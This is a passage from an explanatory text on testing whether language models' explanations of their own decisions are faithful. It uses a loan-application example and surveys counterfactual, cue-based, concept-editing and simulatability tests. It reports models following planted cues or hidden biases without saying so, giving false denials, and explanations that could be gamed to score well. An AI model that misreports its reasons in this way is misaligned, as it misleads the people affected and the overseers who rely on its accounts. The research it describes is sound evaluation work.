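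### Putting attributions into sentences

Another approach is to calculate attributions and put them into words. For applicant 100, a template could produce "Compared with an applicant who has everything in order, your debt lowered your score by 0.5 and your lack of a stable job lowered it by 0.2." The sentence is formulaic, but it reports the Shapley values without adding errors.

A second language model could rewrite it as "Your debt was the main problem, but a stable job would have got you the loan." That sounds friendlier, but the second half is false, as row 101 shows. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such rewriting can over-interpret attributions, omit some or invent causal claims. They recommend restrictive prompts, a fixed output format and a verification step. For the loan, verification could mean comparing every number in the text with the attributions and running the model to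 check every promised outcome.

### Asking the model for a counterfactual

The bank can also ask its model what would have had to be different for the decision to change, and check the reply by running the model once with that change. The search programs described earlier test their candidates on the model, but a language model usually writes its suggestion without testing it, so the suggestion's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts its own answer.

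Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such suggestions are valid and whether they are minimal. Finding the smallest sufficient change requires the model's answer to every possible input, so they built three complete datasets, larger versions of the loan table:

- Income has 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the model predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000.
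- House prices has 1,600 combinations of area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model predicts whether the house costs more than $1.5 million.
- Heart disease has 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the model predicts whether the patient has the disease.

The models tested were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, all now old. Each model first classified every input, then had to revise each one so that its own answer would change. One prompt asked for any such revision, while the other asked for the smallest and explained how to measure the size of a change.

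To check validity, the researchers looked up the answer the model had given to the revised input in a fresh context, meaning a separate conversation. Otherwise, the original answer would still have been in the prompt and could have influenced the new one. They measured the distance between two inputs z and z′ as

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

where p is the number of features and rangeₖ is the largest possible difference in feature k. With z* as the nearest input that gets the other answer,

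excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

On the loan table, each change adds 1/3 to the distance. If the model suggests that applicant 100 both lower her debt and find a stable job (111), the excess distance is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Suggesting 110 gives 0, an exact match. These are the averages over the seven models, with excess distance covering valid suggestions only:

| Dataset | Request | Valid | Excess distance | Exact minimal change |
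|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | any change | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| Heart disease | smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

When the models were free to make any change, they usually made changes that were far too large. To push a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Nearly any model would predict a high price for that house, so the suggestion reveals almost nothing about o3.

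When asked for the smallest change, the models usually made one too small to change their answer. No model found the exact minimal counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any dataset. The low excess distances in these rows also make the models look better than they are, because a tiny edit is most likely to work on inputs already close to a different answer.

Some failures are expected in this task, because a model with a rough but unbiased idea of where its answer changes would fall short about half the time if it aimed just past that point. But average validity was well below half on all three datasets, so the edits seem to have been systematically too small as well as imprecise.

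### Why the models missed

Mayne and colleagues considered three explanations for the failures, one of which was that the models had no stable boundary between their two answers. When they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, its answers varied only in a narrow band. They also found that 91.4% of its invalid suggestions stayed invalid under all 50 wordings, so instability explains few of the failures.

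The models might also have failed the main task because they could not calculate the distance. In a separate test, they had to pick the nearest of four houses, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Models without extended reasoning scored 58% to 72%, so trouble calculating distance may have held them back. The reasoning models scored 98% to 100%, and o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials, yet they still failed the main task.

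The remaining possibility is that models cannot predict their own answers. In the 30 reasoning texts that the researchers read from the larger DeepSeek model, it calculated distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer. It often described the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. When a prompt gave explicit steps for predicting its own answers, the model attempted to do so, but its predictions were often wrong and validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. This evidence comes from one model, and its written reasoning may not show everything it computed.

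Randl and colleagues propose getting around the problem by sampling many different counterfactuals and keeping those that pass a validity check. If each attempt independently had a 36% chance of success, seven attempts would give a 96% chance of at least one valid answer. On average, their method was 16 times faster than SHAP. The guarantee comes from the check, so this is another search method, with the language model supplying the candidates.

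### Counterfactuals for text

Researchers can't list every possible edit to a text, so they can measure whether an edit is small but not whether it is the smallest possible. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and a yes-or-no version of e-SNLI. Each model classified a text, edited it to reverse its own answer, and then classified the edited version.

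With the basic prompt, the share of reviews whose classification flipped rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Across both tasks, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship with general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion weights, while Kalyvas and colleagues started at 1 billion.

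Large models may also have done better here because replacing a word alters the input more than changing an age by a year. One example changes "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit flips the answer but doesn't show which of the criticisms mattered.

Kalyvas and colleagues compared the basic prompt with two variants. One kept the original classification in the conversation, and the other had the model list the words behind its answer before editing them. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, flip rates averaged 62% for the basic prompt, 65% with the conversation history and 63% with the word list. Listing words usually produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the passages human annotators had marked as important.

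The paper concludes that listing words makes the explanations less faithful. But compared with the basic prompt, the flip rate fell in only 9 of the 20 combinations, and 6 of those 9 involved the three largest Qwen models. It is safer to conclude that agreement with human annotators can improve without the flip rate improving.

The advantage of larger models also depends on the set-up. When Wang and colleagues used all three e-SNLI labels and had models pick keywords first, Qwen2.5-7B flipped its answer in 64.8% of cases and the 72B version in 61.2%.

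### Predicting the effect of a missing input

Newer models have trouble with a related task, predicting how they would answer if they had information that is missing. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested ten models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. A model might get a film's plot summary without its poster, name the film's genres, and predict what it would answer if it also had the poster. The researchers then gave it both.

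Answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed. On the film task, a median of 70.1% of answers changed, while the median prediction was at most 9.6% on every task.

The wording of the prompt contributed to this, because it told models to expect to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that hint for two models, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across the alternative wordings they tried, actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 cases.

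A model has no information about what's on a poster it hasn't been shown, so some of these errors don't reflect poor self-knowledge. Two other tasks avoid this problem by presenting the same mathematical information as text and as a picture. In these tasks, restoring the text still changed up to 82% of a model's answers, although the text added no new information.

### Compressed models

Companies often save memory by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, for instance 8 or 4 instead of 32. Wang and colleagues quantised six Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with three common techniques and compared their explanations with those of the originals. On average, faithfulness fell by 3.9% for written reasons and 1.5% for counterfactuals.

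Some individual effects are much larger than the averages. One faithfulness test inserts a bias into the prompt and checks whether the explanation reflects it. On e-SNLI, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 41.8% on this test, down from 90.0% for the original. But its score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 on another test, which compares the words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, all five compressed versions produced valid e-SNLI counterfactuals slightly more often than the original.

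Wang and colleagues also had 48 people rate explanations for coherence and trustworthiness, and compression lowered these ratings by up to 8.5%. Ratings by other language models did not reliably agree with the human ratings. Since no compression technique was best on every measure, a bank that compresses its model should test the explanations again.

### Does a model have special access to its own reasons?

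Herrewijnen and colleagues, following Sarkar, argue that language models have no access to the process that produced their answers. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text.

A language model explaining its own answer can have access to information that an outside observer lacks. If it gives the explanation in the same conversation, it can use attention to draw on values it computed while reaching the answer. Even in a fresh context, it has the same weights and could in principle work out internally what it would answer. Researchers test whether models use these advantages by comparing a model's predictions about itself with predictions about it from another model that has the same outside information.

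Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found in *Looking Inward* that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same facts about it. They trained models to answer questions about hypothetical prompts, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on the same facts about Llama. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o.

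Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without giving it any new questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. They suggest that a model may internally simulate its answer and then work out the requested property from it.

The advantage disappeared on tasks closer to explaining a decision. Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o 76.5% at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user. Models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

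A model may predict itself better than another model does for reasons other than introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences between the two models could produce the same result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work finding that models predict similar models better, with no extra advantage for predicting themselves. The paper's own interpretation is that a model benefits from having its own learned concepts, which doesn't require awareness of how it processes information.

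In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better for predicting its other answers, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on their scale, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence that self-explanations carry some extra information. But they only compared models across families, so similar models might still explain each other just as well.

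In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same advantage in questions about the causes of behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function whose parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself.

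Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models without special training had almost no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

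The positive results mostly concern short, simple outputs or small differences between explanations, so they give little reason to trust a model's account of a particular decision more than an outsider's. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of the models' own past behaviour, the correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28.

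## Testing whether a written explanation names what changed the answer

A model's explanation of its own decision may be no better than an outsider's, but an outsider can test it by changing something in the input and running the model again. If the answer changes, the new explanation should mention the change to the input.

Suppose the bank's language model refuses applicant 100 but approves the same application with low debt (110). The explanation of the approval should mention the low debt. If it mentions only her high income, it fails the test, even though income also contributed to the approval (the model refuses 010).

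### Inserting a word

Atanasova and colleagues turned this procedure into the counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). The test inserts a word into the input, typically an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. For up to 46% of the inputs in a dataset, a program trained to find influential words found at least one that changed the answer but that the explanation didn't mention. Combining the program with random insertion raised the maximum to 59%.

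Those percentages depend on how hard one looks, because every extra word is another chance to catch an omission. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for instance, tries 20 insertions per input. A steadier score uses only the words that changed the answer:

counterfactual test = words that changed the answer and appear in the explanation / all words that changed the answer

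*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. One sentence describes an older man sweeping the ground while somebody enters a building, and the other is "An older man is outdoors". Qwen2.5-72B gave a 99.8% probability that the first sentence didn't settle whether the man was outdoors, and explained that he could be sweeping inside a building. When "greyish" was inserted before "building", the model gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors. It now explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and didn't mention "greyish".

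This explanation leaves out what changed the answer, because it doesn't say why the same sweeping was inconclusive the first time. The model may still have really relied on the sweeping the second time. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, note a limitation that Atanasova and colleagues themselves acknowledged: an inserted word may shift the model's focus to other parts of the input.

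Mayne and colleagues object that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural text. Siegel and colleagues found that many of the insertions a language model rated in the top 20% for naturalness were still very strange, so they kept only the top 5%.

### Counting the unnecessary mentions too

The counterfactual test has a loophole. An explanation that repeats the whole input mentions every inserted word and gets a perfect score, but says nothing about which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 and proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which also looks at the words that had little effect. It first measures how far each insertion moved the model's probabilities:

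t = ½ Σ |p(y | original input) − p(y | altered input)|, summed over the possible answers y

For "greyish", t is 0.94. The score is then the correlation between t and m, where m is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't:

CCT = Σ (mᵢ − m̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here i runs over the insertions, and m̄ and t̄ are averages. Using t also fixes a second problem, which is that the original test counts a word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% but not one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

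The two tests can give very different results. Llama 2 70B's explanations mentioned 76% of the words that changed its answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions, compared with 71% on e-SNLI. But its CCT was much lower on the common-sense questions (0.08) than on e-SNLI (0.41). The common-sense explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

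CCT needs the model's probabilities, which companies often don't release. The 2025 paper therefore introduces phi-CCT, which records only whether the answer changed. Suppose we insert 100 words, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 12 | 8 |
| Answer stayed the same | 8 | 72 |

The counterfactual test gives 12/20 = 0.6. Labelling the four cells a, b, c and d, row by row,

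phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √( (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) )

which is (864 − 64) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 0.5. Across Siegel and colleagues' experiments, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT, while the original test accounted for 9%. Little is lost by leaving out the probabilities, at least for averages over many insertions.

### Longer explanations

Suppose the same model writes longer explanations when asked to be comprehensive. They mention 18 of the 20 words that changed the answer, but also 32 of the 80 that didn't.

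| | Short | Long | Repeats the whole input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the 20 words that changed the answer | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Mentions of the other 80 | 8 | 32 | 80 |
| Counterfactual test | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| phi-CCT | 0.5 | 0.4 | undefined |
| F-AUROC for this style alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The counterfactual test favours the long explanations and phi-CCT favours the short ones. (For the repeated input, phi-CCT is zero divided by zero, because the mentions never vary.) The preference for short explanations isn't a fixed feature of phi-CCT. It depends on how many insertions change the answer:

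phi-CCT = √k (T − F) / √( (kT + F)(k(1 − T) + 1 − F) )

where T is the share of influential words that the explanation mentions, F is the same share for the other words, and k is the number of influential words divided by the number of others. When influential words are rare, unnecessary mentions cost more than omissions. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B. With that rate, our short explanations would score 0.19 and the long ones 0.12, even though T and F are the same as before.

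F-AUROC removes the dependence on k. To compute it, we prompt the model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot T against F for each. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points, with the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) added. It ranges from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for a model that can mention exactly the right words. Our short and long styles score 0.75 separately and 0.825 together, because a model that can provide either level of detail scores higher.

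### What a model can score without conveying anything

Siegel and colleagues call a test α-gameable if a model can score α even when what its explanations mention is statistically independent of what affected its answers. They prove that the counterfactual test is 1-gameable on every dataset, using a model that answers at random and repeats its input as its explanation. CCT and phi-CCT are at most 0-gameable, because two independent quantities have zero correlation in the long run. F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable, which is its lowest possible score, because independence makes T and F equal and puts every point on the diagonal.

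These theorems rule out scoring well with no information, but not other ways to game the scores. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on one of these scores could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, since those are the only words the test inserts, or to list influential words without explaining how they relate to the answer.

The tests covered 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. The open models had 0.5 to 72 billion weights. All the models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling couldn't change an answer. Larger models generally scored higher, and a later section compares this trend with other evidence.

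Many differences between models were differences in explanation length. Pretrained models, which had not learned to follow instructions, copied the length of the human-written examples in their prompts. Their explanations were shorter than those of instruction-following models on two datasets and longer on the third, and T and F changed together with length. A reader comparing the models on only one score could easily have mistaken this for a difference in faithfulness.

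The datasets also have a weakness that better formulas can't fix. Common-sense questions often have one natural solution, so a capable model may use the same reason that a person would give. It can then score well by writing what a person would say, without reporting its own reasoning. The scores are weaker evidence about cases where the model's real reason is one people would object to.

### Planting a cue

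Adding a random adjective seldom changes an answer, so researchers often plant a cue, text chosen to push the model towards a particular answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 by adding suggested answers to prompts, or by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always (A). Models followed these cues without mentioning them in their chains of thought.

Newer models are trained to reason at length before answering, which gives them more room to mention a cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mention cues significantly more often than models without this training, even after accounting for false positives. This adjustment matters because cue tests, like the counterfactual test, usually give a perfect score to a model that mentions every cue.

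Models do not always acknowledge the cues that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young used the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. In the 10,276 cases where a cue changed the answer, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged cues based on a user's opinion 53.9% of the time and "consistency" cues 35.5% of the time.

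The rates depend on who or what decides whether a text acknowledges a cue. Young had found earlier that three automatic classifiers, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the cue was a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Differences of a few points between models in such studies are therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

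A keyword search found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise a cue's influence and then suppress mention of it. This is weak evidence of suppression, because a text can contain the right words without attributing the answer to the cue, and final answers are usually shorter. The difference still matters to a user who sees only the final answer.

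Another objection, from Parcalabescu and Frank, is that nobody should expect a model to mention a cue it doesn't recognise. They also show that a model can pass a cue test because the cue doesn't affect its answers, which is how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, got 100% on one with e-SNLI. Rates like Young's avoid this problem by counting only the answers that changed.

### Mentioning a cue without admitting its effect

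A chain of thought can say "the user prefers X" and then argue for X as if on the merits. Most cue tests would count this as an acknowledgement. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, count only texts that state an intention to tailor the answer. They use three rates:

- cue-following = answers that take the preferred side / all answers with a cue
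- verbalised commitment = cue-following answers whose reasoning states the intention / all cue-following answers
- unverbalised adoption = cue-following × (1 − verbalised commitment)

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those state the intention, unverbalised adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

The cues indicated a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, in scenarios like a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Some cues summarized the preference, while the model had to infer it from others, such as emails or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool return (the output of a program the model had called).

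All 15 open-weight models stated the intention less often when the cue was raw material, and also when it came through a tool rather than in a user message. The difference between user message and tool ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Failure to recognise the cue is unlikely to explain this, because in a separate task 11 of the models identified which side each text pointed to, and all 11 were right more than 80% of the time.

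Coincidence could explain part of it. An answer counts as following the cue if it takes the preferred side, and between 43% and 58% of answers did so in each condition. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by using only cases where the model had no firm position without the cue. But some answers may still have taken the preferred side for other reasons, and in those cases the model had no intention to follow the cue that it could have stated. If models ignored tool returns more often, coincidences would make up a larger share of the apparent cue-following there.

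A system prompt asking models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the difference between user messages and tools for only 7 of the 15 models. For Qwen 3.5, the difference narrowed mostly because unverbalised adoption rose for user messages, which is not an improvement. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 0.07.

### Is leaving out a cue always unfaithful?

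Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any readable account of a large network's computation has to leave things out. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a cue test were faithful by other measures. When models could use more computation to generate their reasoning, they mentioned the cue more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned cue can change the answer by changing the chain of thought.

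This happens in the earlier example, where an applicant's name leads the model to write "employment looks insecure". The applicant doesn't learn that her name mattered, which may be the one thing she needs to know. An omission is therefore good evidence that an explanation has left out a cause, but weaker evidence that the stated reasoning had no effect.

### Editing a whole concept

People asking about a decision usually want to know how factors like debt, age or gender affected it, not how single words did. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

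Their general method has a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. It then compares two quantities for each concept C:

- causal effect = average of KL(answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original), over the edits to C
- explanation-implied effect = share of explanations, for the original and edited questions, that present C as an influence

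KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities across the concepts in a question. Unlike the counterfactual test, this score uses explanations of the original answer as well as those written after an edit.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, where one checks the oven and the other asks for help with measurements. It then asks who is "generally incompetent".

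| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity as the reason. Without the wealth information, both often picked the man who asked for help, though the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the models not to judge people whose social group is mentioned, and that the explanations hid this. GPT-3.5 also became more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was the rich one.

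Across 30 questions of this type, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these scores don't reliably rank the models. It is more useful to look at what each model's explanations left out. GPT-3.5 had the best score, but its explanations more often omitted the influence of social bias, which is arguably worse than omitting the influence of caution.

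The same method found omissions in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations of its answers to medical exam questions. In one question, about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on the model's answer (0.32). The explanations never mentioned it but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. The method can go wrong when concepts are closely related or when the second model rewrites the question incorrectly.

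### Searching for unstated biases

A bank that tests its model only for gender and age bias will miss a preference for formal writing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of what to test. A language model reads a small sample of inputs and proposes concepts that might matter. For each concept, the program writes two versions of every application, one that emphasises the concept and one that removes or reverses it. It then compares how often the decision flips in each direction, using a statistical threshold that is stricter the more concepts it tests. A concept counts as an unverbalised bias if it has a significant effect and the model being tested cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

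On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. Two of the applications had identical finances and differed by a sentence about religion. The model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one and said creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

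Five of the seven models favoured women, by up to 2.8 points, without any mention of this in their explanations. Gemma 3 27B favoured fluent English by 4.8 points and a formal tone by 4.4. "Bias" here means any systematic effect, and some of these effects could be defensible. To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret biases through its instructions. The search found 85% of them and correctly excluded all the biases stated openly in its explanations.

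The definition of "cites" may make Grok 4.1 Fast look better than it is, because dismissing a factor counts as citing it. The model often dismisses an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did affect the decision, that statement is a false denial, which is worse than not mentioning the background. Word-matching tests like phi-CCT also count such dismissals as mentions, and they miss synonyms.

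### Comparing what drove the answer with what drove the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's method, CC-SHAP, avoids edited questions and the problem of deciding what counts as a mention. It calculates Shapley values φ for the input tokens twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, where it averages over the tokens of the explanation. To make the two comparable, it converts each value into a share:

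rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two lists of shares, which is 1 when they match and can go down to −1.

Compared with baseline 111, debt contributes 0.5 to the refusal of applicant 100 and her job contributes 0.2, so the shares are 0.71 for debt, 0.29 for the job and 0 for income. Suppose the model's explanation, "refused for lack of a stable job", depended mostly on the job entry, with shares of 0.2 for debt and 0.8 for the job. CC-SHAP would then be 0.59, whereas it would be 1 if the explanation depended on the entries in the same proportions as the decision.

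Most scores were close to zero. On e-SNLI, Llama 2 7B scored −0.11 and its chat version scored 0.13 for explanations written after the answer. The calculation took about four minutes per example, so the tests used only 100 examples per task.

CC-SHAP doesn't examine the content of an explanation. The false explanation "Her debt played no part" might get a high score because it depends heavily on the debt entry. Low scores are also ambiguous, because writing a grammatical sentence uses the input differently from choosing between "approve" and "refuse".

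Parcalabescu and Frank object that such tests measure only self-consistency, and they acknowledge that the objection applies to CC-SHAP too. A model could produce its answer and its explanation by separate internal processes that happen to agree, so passing doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. Failing a test that edits the input is more informative, because we know the edit changed the answer and the explanation omits this.

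### Causes that the tests miss

Like occlusion, inserting one word at a time misses causes that can substitute for each other, such as a high income and a stable job when either is enough to get a loan applicant with low debt approved.

The automated search can find only the biases that its language model proposes, and the model proposed them after reading just 30 applications. The search also discarded 42% of the candidate biases because the edits to the applications might have changed something else. It can also overcount unstated biases, because it still counts a bias as unstated when a model cites a proxy for it, such as a hobby that is more common in one group.

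Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaithCoT-Bench* that a good average also doesn't settle whether a particular explanation is faithful. They had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought individually, looking for signs such as skipped steps. The experts agreed closely, but they saw only the text, so they could have passed a fluent account that leaves out the real cause. The bank can test applicant 100's explanation better by editing her application and rerunning the model. This can catch an explanation that leaves out her debt, but not one that leaves out her postcode if nobody changed the postcode.

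## Testing whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model

If an explanation shows how the bank's model decides, we should be able to use it to predict what the model will do with other applicants. Simulatability is how well a reader of the explanation can make these predictions. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so a test of simulatability doesn't have to settle what counts as mentioning a factor. The reader can be a person, but researchers mostly use another language model because it costs less.

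Unlike a cue test, the prediction test also works on models that ignore planted cues. In a summary of their own work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such cues reliably and that Anthropic dropped its cue test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Young's results show that many open-weight models still follow cues.

### Predicting with and without the explanation

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had a reader model predict the same answer that the explanation was about. A reader can get this right without learning anything about the model's reasons, for instance by guessing from the input alone, so they subtracted the reader's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. An explanation can also reveal the answer, as "refused because of the debt" does, so they calculated the improvement separately for explanations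 that revealed the answer and those that didn't, then averaged the two. Even the explanations people wrote for e-SNLI revealed the answer about 97% of the time.

Asking readers to predict the model's answer to a different question keeps an explanation from passing the test just by restating the original answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, gives the example of a model that answers that bacon is hard to get in Casablanca, with the explanation that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is uncommon. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but the model answers that pork belly isn't hard to find. Chen and colleagues measure precision, the share of such predictions that match the model's real answers. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how factual and persuasive the explanation was.

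High precision may only mean that the questions were easy. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues therefore have the reader predict twice:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The reader sees the question, the answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question.
3. The reader predicts again, this time with the explanation.
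4. The model answers the related question, which settles whether each prediction was right.

Over many questions, this gives two scores:

- simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation
- normalised simulatability gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09. The largest possible gain is 0.30, so the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the reader's errors. A normalised gain of 1 means the reader predicts perfectly with the explanations, and a negative value means the explanations made the reader's predictions less accurate.

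Suppose the reader knows that the model refused applicant 100. If the explanation is "debt too high", the reader predicts that the model will approve applicant 110, whose debt is low, and refuse applicant 101, whose debt is high. Both predictions are right. If the explanation is "no stable job", the reader expects the model to approve 101, who has a stable job, and refuse 110, who doesn't, and gets both wrong.

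### Choosing the related inputs

The score depends heavily on which related inputs the test uses. Suppose that without an explanation, the reader assumes everyone gets the same answer as applicant 100, and that with one, the reader treats the factor it names as the only one that matters. The normalised gains are then:

| Related applicants | "Debt too high" | "No stable job" |
|---|---|---|
| One entry changed (000, 110, 101) | 1 | −1 |
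| One or two entries changed (adds 010, 001, 111) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Any entries changed (adds 011) | 0.67 | 0 |

"Debt too high" scores perfectly when only one entry changes, but it fails on 010, where income and debt both change. Testing on related inputs that are too close to the original therefore can't show whether an explanation leaves out an interaction. The score for "no stable job" rises back to 0 because 011 and 111 have stable jobs, although the model approves them only because they also have low debt.

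Related inputs that are too far from the original test the reader's general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen's work, in which a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. However good the explanation is, the reader can't predict the model's answer without knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

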